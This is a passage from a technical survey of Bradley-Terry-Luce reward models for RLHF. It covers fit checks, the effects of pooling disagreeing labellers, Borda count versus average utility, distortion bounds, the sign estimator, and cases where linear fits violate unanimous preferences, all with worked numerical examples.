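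The decomposition still helps the developer decide what to fix. Better features can reduce the embedding loss. If most of the loss is agreement cost even with a flexible score function, the developer instead needs a model that accounts for the pair, the menu or the person. With a linear last layer, part of the agreement cost may come from linearity, and new features can reduce that part.

### When only the order matters

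The best-known defence of the BTL model does not require its probabilities to be correct. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that a reward model used to pick the best answer only has to rank answers correctly, because any increasing function of the true utility would pick the same answer. The BTL model is one way to learn such a function, but others should work too.

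To test this, they trained ordinary classifiers to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and used the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. They compared these with BTL reward models in more than 12,000 runs, covering six LLMs and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each trained model picked the answer it scored highest out of 500 for a prompt, and the existing reward model that had supplied the training labels judged the picks. The classifiers generally did better, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Their performance also fell less than BTL's as errors became more common.

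These results support the claim that BTL is unnecessary, perhaps more strongly than Sun and colleagues suggest. Their simulated labeller erred with a probability that was a logistic function of the difference in true reward, so the BTL rule was exactly right for these labels. The classifiers still often picked better answers than the BTL model did. For the same reason, the experiments can't show that BTL works when its assumptions are false. Every answer had a true scalar score, so there were no cycles and no disagreements between labellers.

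False assumptions can also make the model rank options in the wrong order. When fitted to all three pairs from the reader who likes balance, the linear model puts A above B, although the reader prefers B. The lunch example has no correct order. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that if every pair is equally likely to be compared and each option has its own score, the fit ranks options by their average win rate, which gives the correct order whenever strong stochastic transitivity holds. They also show that when some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit can get the order wrong even with strong stochastic transitivity and unlimited data. Options that face different opponents can be ranked only by using the assumed curve, and a wrong curve can reverse their order.

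Ranking the responses correctly is not enough in the last stage of RLHF, where the size of the rewards also matters. In the earlier example with rewards of 3.5 for A and 3.0 for B, the best LLM gives A 62% of the time. Cubing the rewards keeps their order but changes them to 42.9 and 27, and the best LLM then gives A practically every time. Adjusting the penalty β can undo multiplying every reward by the same positive number, but not a change like cubing, which stretches some gaps more than others.

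The sizes of reward differences also matter when developers average rewards over prompts. Suppose a new version of an LLM improves nine answers in ten by 1 unit and makes the tenth worse by 12, perhaps because it contains dangerous advice. The average change is −0.3. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly but caps differences at 3 would give an average gain of 0.6. The experiments by Sun and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because they picked the best of 500 answers, which uses only the order of the scores. Their defence works well for choosing among finished answers to one prompt, but it is much weaker for training an LLM or deciding which of two LLMs is better.

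### Checking the fit

The most direct check is to add the log-odds around a triangle of options, which should sum to zero if the model holds. For pizza over curry, curry over noodles and noodles over pizza, the sum is 3 log 2, or 2.08. With 50 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.5, so the violation would be clear.

Most RLHF datasets contain no triangles, because each answer appears in only one comparison. A developer can create some by collecting three answers to each of many prompts and having labellers compare every pair. One label per pair is enough for a crude test. If the labels are independent and the BTL model is true, the probability of a cycle is at most one quarter, which it reaches only when the three answers are equally good. A higher share of cycles over many prompts, like the third that our colleagues would produce, would rule out the model, but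 a lower share would not confirm it.

Another common check is calibration. Among new comparisons where the model gives the first answer a 60% chance, the first answer should win about 60% of the time. This is easy to test on any dataset, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. For the reader who likes balance, the linear fit gives a 61% chance both to A over B and to B over C. The true figures are 38% and 82%, which average 60%, so the calibration looks almost perfect even though the model has the preference between A and B backwards. Checking calibration separately for different kinds of pair, such as long answers and short ones, would expose the error.

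We can also compare the BTL model with a saturated model, which has a separate probability for every pair. With m options, the saturated model has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 more free parameters than BTL. If BTL is true and the sample is large, twice the improvement in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom. For the three dishes, the expected improvement passes the usual 5% threshold at about 12 comparisons per pair. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a test for many options and few comparisons of each pair. When every pair among m options is compared k times, the smallest departure from BTL that any test can reliably detect shrinks like 1/√(mk), so having many options can make up for having few comparisons per pair.

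Tang and colleagues tested the BTL model on eight real datasets. For most of the datasets, they estimated scores from half of the games, then checked whether adding those scores as extra features improved a BTL model fitted to the other half. If BTL were true, the extra features should not help. They rejected the model on all eight datasets, usually with very strong evidence. The evidence was weakest for Chatbot Arena, with a p-value of 0.001. They had failed to reject BTL there using the standard extra features, so they tried different ones, and a p-value from a second attempt overstates the evidence.

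They then compared the predictions of Elo, which updates BTL scores after each game, with those of a method that predicts each game from the previous results between the same two competitors. The table gives the average log loss for four of the datasets. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693.

| Dataset | Competitors | Games per competitor | Elo | Separate rate for each pair |
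|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 39 | 0.571 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 53 | 0.624 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone (card game) | 27 | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6853 |

Elo predicted better than the flexible method on every dataset here except Hearthstone, although the BTL model is false for all of them. Tang and colleagues explain that the flexible method makes more mistakes while it learns its many rates, and that these mistakes outweigh its advantage when each pair rarely meets. In Chatbot Arena, each pair of LLMs met about 180 times on average, and the flexible method was still slightly behind. The departures from BTL there seem real but too small to matter much for prediction.

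This is reassuring about rankings of whole LLMs but is weaker evidence about reward models for single answers. Sun and colleagues note that an LLM in the Arena takes part in thousands of comparisons, whereas a typical answer in a reward dataset takes part in one. That is too few to estimate a separate rate for each pair of answers, so the nearest substitute for a saturated model is a network that takes both answers as input together. If the network predicts new comparisons clearly better than the scalar reward does, the preferences contain patterns that the scalar reward misses. If it doesn't, the dataset may be too small for the network to learn such patterns.

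## Fitting one set of weights to people who disagree

Suppose every reader follows the linear BTL model exactly, but with personal weights. Half the readers have weights of (2, 0) on correctness and brevity, and half have weights of (1, 1). The step from C to B adds a point of correctness and removes a point of brevity, and so does the step from B to A. Each step raises utility by 2 for the first group and leaves it unchanged for the second. If a randomly chosen reader judges each pair, the pooled choice probability is the average of the two groups' probabilities.

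| Choice | First group | Second group | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| A over B | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| A over C | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |

The BTL model requires the log-odds of A over C to be 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60, a probability of about 83%. The first group already picks the more correct answer 88% of the time after one step, so a second step can raise that group's rate by at most 12 points and the pooled rate by at most 6. The pooled rate stays below 75% however many steps separate two answers. No scores can therefore reproduce the pooled probabilities, even though the model fits each reader perfectly and there is no cycle.

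Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single BTL model cannot in general represent a mixture of BTL models. They also give a useful approximation. If the utility difference between two options has mean m and variance V across people, then

pooled probability ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V.

The second derivative σ″ is negative when m is positive, so disagreement pulls the pooled probability towards one half. For a single step in the example, m and V are both 1, and the formula lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.69. The pull is stronger for pairs that people disagree about more, so pooling doesn't shrink all the utilities by the same factor and can change their order.

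### How much each person counts

A single score for a divided population has to stand for something, and Aouad and colleagues take the average of people's utilities as the target. The pooled fit can miss this target badly. Suppose that an option gives 70% of people 1 unit more utility than the alternative and gives the other 30% 5 units less. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the option is worse on average. But people choose it with probability

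0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−5) = 0.512 + 0.002 = 0.514.

The fitted score is therefore slightly positive, at 0.06. Making the loss larger hardly changes the score. A person who loses 5 units already rejects the option 99.3% of the time, so someone who loses 1,000 units can reject it only slightly more often. With losses of 1,000, the average falls to −299.3, but the fitted score is still positive.

Aouad and colleagues describe the bias exactly for one case. If utilities are linear and the feature differences z follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the pooled weights point in the same direction as the average over people of

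ω(w) w, where ω(w) is the average of p(1 − p) over pairs, and p = σ(w · z).

p(1 − p) is the variance of a person's choice. It is 0.25 for someone who is completely undecided and close to 0 for someone who nearly always makes the same choice, so the fit gives more weight to people who are more undecided.

At the best fit the gradient is zero, so the average of σ(ŵ · z) z under the fitted weights ŵ equals the average of σ(w · z) z over people and pairs. If z is normally distributed, then by Stein's lemma the average of σ(w · z) z is the covariance matrix of z times ω(w) w. Applying this to both sides and cancelling the covariance matrix gives the result.

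Suppose half the readers have weights (1, 0) on correctness and brevity, half have weights (0, 5), and the two feature differences are independent with variance 1. The average weights, (0.5, 2.5), count brevity five times as much as correctness. But ω is 0.207 for the first group and 0.075 for the second, so the pooled fit counts brevity only 1.8 times as much. The fitted direction is about 17 degrees from the average.

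For very large weights, ω shrinks in inverse proportion to their size, so the product ω(w) w levels off instead of vanishing. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the fit ignores people in the limit as their preferences become very strong. In this example, a person with enormous weights has about 1.9 times as much influence as a person with weights of size 1. Decided people still count for more than undecided ones, but by much less than their utilities would imply.

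### The Borda count

If every option has its own free score and all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted model ranks options by their average win rate, as Tang and colleagues found for Elo-style ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for pooled data and calls the win rate an option's Borda count, after the voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below them on each ballot.

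The ranking follows the win rates because the best-fitting scores û must predict each option's total wins correctly:

Σ_b σ(û(a) − û(b)) = Σ_b P(a over b).

The left side is larger for options with higher scores, so the scores and the win rates put the options in the same order. This argument works only if each option's score can take any value. If the scores must come from a linear utility, the fit can even contradict a preference that everyone shares.

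Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of readers.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Two groups slightly prefer it to the short one, and their members pick it 73% of the time. The other group prefers the short one three times as strongly, but its members can pick the short one at most 100% of the time. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", although one could also call the medium summary a reasonable compromise.

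The Borda count also depends on which other options people see. In another of their examples, half of the population gives answers A, B and C utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average utility, and C is nobody's favourite. The fit ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the answers that people compare, but ranks A first if C makes up 4%.

Shirali and colleagues also applied both rules to a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for the possible replies from how often Republicans, Democrats and others gave each one. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although that reply was second or third in every group, while the average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in the mix of replies being compared changed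 the Borda winner. The survey is better evidence that the two rules differ than that either is wrong, because a population doesn't have to share one reply about personal plans.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order and the average order agree if each person's departure from the average utility is independent across options and has the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. Disagreement about weights rarely has this form. A reader who cares unusually much about correctness values every highly correct answer more than other readers do, so the departures are not independent, and they are larger for some options than for others.

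Their main experiment used a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on all the pairs gets no information about which criterion was used for each, so the effect is the same as pooling two groups of people. They trained reward models on the helpfulness pairs, on the harmlessness pairs, and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

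| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy is a model that learns a distribution of utilities for each response. The spread of the distribution indicates where the labels conflict, and a developer can score each response by the low end of its distribution. With one version of the model, this cautious scoring cut the share of harmful responses scored higher to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The benefit came from the cautious scoring, since the same model's share was 32.1% when it used average scores, which was worse than the standard model's.

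### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

No fitting procedure can recover average utility in general if each person makes only one comparison. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove this with a population whose choices all look like coin flips. They assume that every person follows the BTL model and that utilities lie in a fixed range. Let this range be from 0 to R, measured in units of the noise, and take R = 5.

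Suppose just under 20% of people give one special option a utility of 5 and every other option 0, while the rest give the special option 0 and every other option 0.5. Everyone is indifferent among the ordinary options. When the special option is compared with an ordinary one, the minority nearly always picks the special option and the majority picks it 38% of the time, which averages to exactly 50%. Every pair therefore splits evenly, and nothing in the data distinguishes the special option from the others. But the special option has an average utility of 1.0, and each ordinary option has 0.4. When there are many options, a method that has to guess will almost always choose one with only 40% of the special option's average utility.

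Gölz and colleagues call this ratio distortion. It is the best average utility that a developer could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst possible population. For one comparison per person, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(R / 2) × (1 + e^(−R)) / (1 − e^(−R)).

This number measures how much the logistic curve bends. Near zero, each unit of utility difference changes the choice probability by about 0.25. A difference of 5 units changes it by 0.493, or 0.099 per unit. The ratio of 0.25 to 0.099 is 2.5, so each unit of utility difference can count up to 2.5 times as much in a small preference as in a large one.

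Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. The policy with the highest average utility cannot beat the Nash mixture more than half the time, and because the curve's bend is limited, its average utility can be only so much higher. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, and the table shows its upper bound when there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| R | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Upper bound for RLHF |
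|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues prove that, for large R, the distortion of RLHF can be at least about R, or twice that of Nash learning. The worst case lies between R and the upper bound.

RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to a reference model. Suppose that 97% of people give options a, b and c utilities of 1, 0 and 5, and that the other 3% give b a utility of 5 and the rest 0. Almost everyone prefers c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (3.6% of the time versus 3.2%) because the small group strongly prefers b. If the data contain a thousand comparisons with c for every comparison of a with b, the fitted model scores b above a. If the reference model also almost never produces c, the penalty for departing from it rules c out, and RLHF chooses b, with an average utility of 0.15, over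 a, with 0.97. In the worst case, the distortion from this mechanism grows exponentially with R.

In the example, people mostly judged an option that the LLM can hardly ever produce. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They prove that a version of RLHF that limits the size of rewards has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible when the compared answers come from the reference model. This is a strong reason to collect comparisons of the LLM's own answers instead of reusing comparisons of another model's answers.

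These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 relative to the best single mixture for that group. These ratios also depend on where zero utility is set. Adding 5 to every utility in the coin-flip example would change the averages from 1.0 and 0.4 to 6.0 and 5.4, and the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1, without changing anyone's choices.

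### Asking the same person again

Average utility can be recovered if each person answers the same comparisons repeatedly, because the repeats show how consistently that person chooses. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove that the number of repeats needed per person grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options, and that no method can improve on this rate.

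One of their methods is easy to calculate. If a person picks an option W times out of d, we estimate its utility advantage for that person as H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. We then average the estimates over people. For someone who picks the option with probability p, the expected value of the estimate is the sum of the first d terms of the series

log(p / (1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

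Each repeat adds a term and brings the estimate closer to the true log-odds. When 70% of people gain 1 and 30% lose 5, one comparison per person gives an expected average of +0.03, which has the wrong sign. Four comparisons per person give +0.006, and five give −0.02. An average of −0.02 is still far from the true average of −0.8, but it is enough to rank the option correctly.

A more obvious method is to fit each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood within its known range and average the results. Aiyer and Shao show that this can need many more repeats, on the order of 1/Δ². When someone's true difference is at the edge of the range, the estimate can err only toward the inside of the range, so averaging over more people does not remove the bias.

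Both results assume that a person's repeated answers are independent. Someone asked the same question five times in a row will probably remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more decided than they are. Repeats are also scarce in existing data. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user, and those votes were usually about different prompts.

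### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the need for repeats by assuming that disagreement is symmetric. For linear utilities, this means that readers with weights w̄ + ε are as common as readers with weights w̄ − ε for any ε, where w̄ is the average of everyone's weights. The assumption covers economists' standard model of varied tastes, in which weights follow a normal distribution.

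Under symmetry, people choose an option more than half the time exactly when its average utility is higher than the other option's. This is because each reader has a mirror image. If two options have the same average utility, the utility difference for one reader is the negative of the difference for their mirror image, so their choice probabilities add up to 1 and the pooled probability is one half. Raising one option's average utility raises everyone's utility difference in its favor by the same amount, which pushes the pooled probability of choosing it above one half.

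The size of the majority is still misleading, so the sign estimator uses only which option the majority prefers. It chooses the weights that rank the chosen option first in as many recorded comparisons as possible. The usual loss penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, but the sign estimator counts every wrong prediction equally.

The standard fit can be wrong even when tastes are symmetric around their average. Suppose half the readers have weights (2, −1) on correctness and brevity, and half have weights (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), so brevity should get no weight. But the second group's preferences are weaker, and the standard fit gives their weights more influence than the first group's. If the feature differences are normal, independent and equally variable, the fit gives brevity a positive weight, about a quarter of the weight on correctness. With enough data, the sign estimator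 finds the direction of the average weights.

Discarding the size of majorities has drawbacks. The sign estimator's error shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. The data must also include close pairs in every direction, because only nearly tied pairs can show exactly where the majority changes sides. The estimator finds only the direction of the weights, so the developer has to set the scale of the rewards another way.

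The loss is also hard to minimise, because small changes to the weights usually leave the number of wrong predictions unchanged. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump from right to wrong with a smooth curve that they make gradually steeper during training. Using a convex loss instead would bring back the bias of the standard fit.

The objective has the same form as the maximum score estimator, an older statistical method that Zhang and Chen (2025) adapt to rankings in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*. Their guarantee assumes instead that there is one true ranking and that, for each pair, every rater agrees with it more often than not. Raters can therefore differ in how carefully or strongly they judge, but not in which of two options they tend to prefer.

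Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. An LLM estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a linear utility to each simulated person, using 2,880 features from another LLM's last layer, and treated the average of these utilities as the truth.

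| | Standard fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the average weights | 63.2° | 41.6° |
| Pairs ordered differently from the average utility | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| The same, with 12 times the variance in preferences | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The improvement is substantial, especially as the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. The angles exaggerate how often the weights misorder pairs. If feature differences were spread equally in all directions, weights 63 degrees off would misorder 35% of pairs. The observed rate was 11.6%, so much of the error lies in directions in which real responses differ little. Some of the error probably also comes from estimating 2,880 weights from limited data. One LLM generated all the preferences, so real people may disagree in ways that the personas do not.

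The sign estimator does not help when 70% of people gain 1 and 30% lose 5. People choose that option 51% of the time, so the estimator gives it a positive score, just as the standard fit does. Utilities are not symmetric around the average here, because nobody is as far above it as the 30% are below it. A developer with one comparison per person cannot check for symmetry, since a lopsided population and a symmetric one can produce the same choice frequencies.

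### Is average utility the right target?

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students. For a minority, this information may decide whether they can afford to go. Mentioning the grants gives higher average utility across users, but a single model fitted to everyone's comparisons does not score it higher.

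The formal case for the average goes back to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities if three conditions hold: each person's preferences over gambles, and society's, satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility; society treats people symmetrically; and society is indifferent whenever everyone is. But Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, while BTL utilities describe how consistently they choose between definite options. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities are not defined over gambles. A developer who adds up BTL utilities therefore needs a further argument that they agree with Harsanyi's before relying on the theorem.

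Shirali and colleagues argue for the average because utilities have no natural zero. Suppose Ann gives two options utilities of 3 and 1, and Ben gives them 1 and 2. Under a rule meant to protect whoever is worse off, we compare the lower utility for each option, so the two options tie. Adding 10 to both of Ann's utilities makes the second option win, and subtracting 10 makes the first win, though neither change affects her choices. The first option has the higher sum of utilities in every case. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities gives the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with their choices.

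Their proof handles differences in the zero point of people's utility scales, but not differences in the unit. It allows any weights in the sum, and equal weights are fair only if one unit of utility means the same for everyone. BTL measures each person's utilities in units of that person's noise, so the 30% who seem to lose 5 units might really lose 1 unit and choose five times as consistently as everyone else. Their choices would be the same in either case, but the average would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 instead of −0.8. The option would then be better than the alternative, and the positive score from the pooled fit, which discounts decided people, would be correct.

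No number of comparisons per person can settle this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that when noise varies between answers, both the utilities and the noise become identifiable if we also know how likely each answer is to exceed two fixed thresholds. Judgements of single answers could supply this information, but they would make utilities comparable between people only if everyone used the same thresholds.

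Majority rule and the Borda count avoid the problem because neither needs a common unit. If people choose without noise, an option's Borda count depends only on its position in each person's ranking, so nobody gains influence by caring more. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But ignoring how much people care also harms the students who need the grants.

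The two rules can also disagree with each other. Suppose that 51 of 100 readers rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other 49 rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the others, so the sign estimator would put it first. But X has a Borda count of 51%, while Y, which everyone ranks first or second, has 74.5%. Y seems the better answer to give to all 100 readers, unless the 51 care far more about the choice than the 49.

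However, the Borda count gives labellers an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan et al. warn. If the 51 readers falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, Y's count falls to 49% and X wins. Majority rule gives labellers no reason to lie about a single pair, but it may produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as it did for the three colleagues choosing lunch.

Average utility is easiest to justify when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else and there is independent evidence of this, as with the grants. A developer could then ask people how much the information matters to them, or include the student's circumstances in x, so that the chatbot can mention grants to those who may need them. For matters of style, where stakes are similar and nobody can defend a common unit of utility, the Borda count or majority rule seems at least as good. A developer who fits one BTL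 model to pooled labels makes this choice of rule by default. Any of these rules counts only the people who supplied labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if those people are unrepresentative contractors, the policy does not optimise society's preferences.

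## When a linear fit contradicts a unanimous preference

Average utility, majority rule and the Borda count can disagree about which answer is best, but if everyone prefers a to b, all three rank a above b. A linear BTL fit may still give b the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al.) proves this in a model called linear social choice. Each person ranks a set of options by a linear utility of the options' features, without noise, and a rule combines the rankings into one set of weights on those same features. Missing features therefore cannot explain the failure.

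They test such rules against two axioms from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every person ranks a above b, the fitted weights do too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices in each pair form a ranking, and some weights can produce it, the rule returns that ranking.

Let ℓ(t) be the loss on one comparison when the rejected option's score exceeds the chosen option's by t. For BTL, ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). Ge and colleagues prove that minimising the total loss can violate both axioms whenever ℓ is convex, never decreases, and is somewhere lower than ℓ(0). These conditions hold for BTL and most of its common substitutes. The proof assumes that everyone supplies a complete ranking, so more data would not help. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof uses an incorrect weight vector, but that a correct one gives the same result.

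### Limited weights and small differences

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with simpler examples, including one with a single person. Suppose this person has weights (0.5, 1) and ranks three options: a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1). The options' utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the person prefers a to c and c to b.

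An unrestricted fit can get all three pairs right. If the weight vector cannot be longer than 1, however, the best fit is about (1, 0.05), which puts b above c. Two of the three comparisons involve a difference of about 1 in the first feature, so using most of the limited length on that feature lowers their loss considerably. The comparison of c with b involves differences of only 0.1, so getting it right would lower the loss very little.

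Developers often impose such a limit by penalising large weights. But when people disagree, the limit arises without any penalty. If two-thirds of people prefer one option to another, the log-odds that best fit that pair alone are log 2, or about 0.69. Higher log-odds would increase the loss, because they would give too low a probability to the choices of the other third. When the two options differ greatly in some feature, log-odds of 0.69 allow only a small weight on that feature.

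### Four answers and two groups

Hollender and Kraiczy's smallest example with disagreement has four options, two of them almost identical. In this version with rounder numbers, each option has a score out of 100 for correctness and another for brevity. Two-thirds of readers care only about correctness and one-third only about brevity.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 60 |
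| Q | 11 | 61 |
| R | 90 | 50 |
| S | 95 | 30 |

Q is better than P on both features, so every reader prefers Q to P. The groups disagree about the other five pairs. The majority ranks the four options S, R, Q, P from best to worst, and the minority ranks them Q, P, R, S. If we compare all six pairs equally often, the fitted weights are 0.0054 per point of correctness and −0.0128 per point of brevity.

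| Comparison | Readers who prefer the first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| R over P | 67% | 64% |
| R over Q | 67% | 64% |
| S over P | 67% | 70% |
| S over Q | 67% | 70% |
| S over R | 67% | 57% |
| Q over P | 100% | 49.8% |

The fitted weight on brevity is negative, even though no reader dislikes brevity. R is 80 points more correct than P, but the log-odds of preferring R to P are only about 0.69, so the weight on correctness can be only about 0.009 per point. At that weight, S's 5-point lead over R in correctness adds only about 0.04 to the log-odds of preferring S. But two-thirds of readers prefer S to R, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.69. The only other difference between the two is that S is 20 points less brief, so the fit can make up the gap by giving brevity a negative weight.

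Under the same weight, Q loses more from its extra point of brevity than it gains from its extra point of correctness, so the fit puts P above Q by 0.007. Correcting the order would lower the loss on that pair by about 0.004 per reader but raise the loss on the other pairs by about 0.007. The fitted ranking, S, R, P, Q, also breaks majority consistency, since weights of (1, 0) would have produced the majority's ranking.

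The result is starker in Hollender and Kraiczy's own coordinates, where one group has weights (1, 0), the other has (0, 1), and the fitted weights are close to (−1, −1). The model penalises both features, even though each group values one and is indifferent to the other.

### Free scores respect unanimity

This failure depends on linearity. If each answer has its own free score and all pairs are compared equally often, BTL ranks answers by their average win rate (Borda count). If everyone ranks a above b, anyone who prefers b to some third answer also prefers a to it, so a has the higher win rate and the higher score. Ge and colleagues credit Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia with showing that BTL satisfies Pareto optimality when the scores are unrestricted.

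Among our four answers, S wins 67% of its comparisons, Q and R each win 56%, and P wins 22%. With free scores, Q ranks above P. But Q ties with R even though two-thirds of readers prefer R to Q, and if the minority who prefer Q were any larger, Q would rank above R. Free scores therefore preserve unanimous preferences but not always majority preferences.

If there are few enough options, a linear utility works as if each option had its own freely chosen score. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that with two features and three options that don't lie on a line, the weights can produce any score differences, so a finite BTL fit to all the pairs always respects unanimity. In a large reward model, the weights can usually produce any score differences among the answers to a single prompt, but not among the answers to all the prompts together.

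### Richer reward functions

Adding a feature fixes the problem in our example. If we include the product of correctness and brevity as a third feature, the weights can give the four answers any scores, and the fit puts Q above P.

However, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can fail in the same way, even when everyone's utility is linear. They first treat the two nearly identical options as one and find the best-fitting scores when each option can be scored freely. Then they place the options so that a linear function, minus the sum of the two features, gives exactly those scores. They use enough options that no other polynomial of the allowed degree gives the same scores, so this function is the only best fit. Finally, they separate the two options slightly, making one better on both features. The best fit changes only slightly, so it still gives the worse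 option a higher score. The construction takes 4 options for a linear function, 8 for a quadratic and 14 for a cubic.

They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Their construction needs 27 options for a hidden layer of two units and 1,683 for a layer of ten. They conjecture that deeper networks on frozen features, and even transformers of a fixed size, can fail too.

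These proofs fix the reward function first and then choose options on which it fails. For any given list of options, a sufficiently flexible function would behave as if each option had its own free score. A reward network with billions of trainable parameters has far more flexibility than 100,000 comparisons can use up, so this mechanism seems unlikely to be a serious problem for it unless a penalty or early stopping constrains the parameters. It is a more realistic concern for a linear layer or a very small network on frozen features.

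### Balancing the comparisons

Another remedy is to keep the reward linear and change the data. Suppose the feature differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if at least two people's weights point in different directions, a linear fit to such data respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that nobody compared. Their result applies to the BTL loss.

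The proof relies on symmetry. When comparisons are evenly spread, the loss on one person's choices depends only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to that person's weights. For a given length, a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose everyone likes some direction x but the fitted weights give it a negative value. We can then tilt the fitted weights towards x, without changing their length, so that their angle to every person's weights shrinks. This lowers the loss on everyone's choices, so the original weights were not the best fit.

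The guarantee still holds if the lengths of the differences vary in the same way in every direction, but it fails if differences tend to be longer in some directions than in others. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with two almost evenly matched groups whose weights point in nearly opposite directions.

Unequal lengths are easy to fix, because dividing each feature difference by its length does not change which option a person with a linear utility prefers. In our example, this is enough to make the fit match the unanimous preference, although the directions of the differences are still far from even. The fit now gives correctness about 2.2 times the weight of brevity and ranks Q above P. It also ranks R above S, although two-thirds of readers prefer S.

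Perfectly even directions do not guarantee majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable in this setting. If 51% of people cared only about correctness and 49% only about brevity, a majority-consistent rule would have to ignore brevity completely, and a shift of two percentage points would make it ignore correctness instead. A compromise between the groups seems more sensible.

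Spreading comparisons evenly across directions is harder than making them equal in length. A developer can give more weight to comparisons in rare directions, but reweighting cannot add a missing direction. With thousands of features, there are far too many directions to cover evenly. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

### Choosing weights by majority contests

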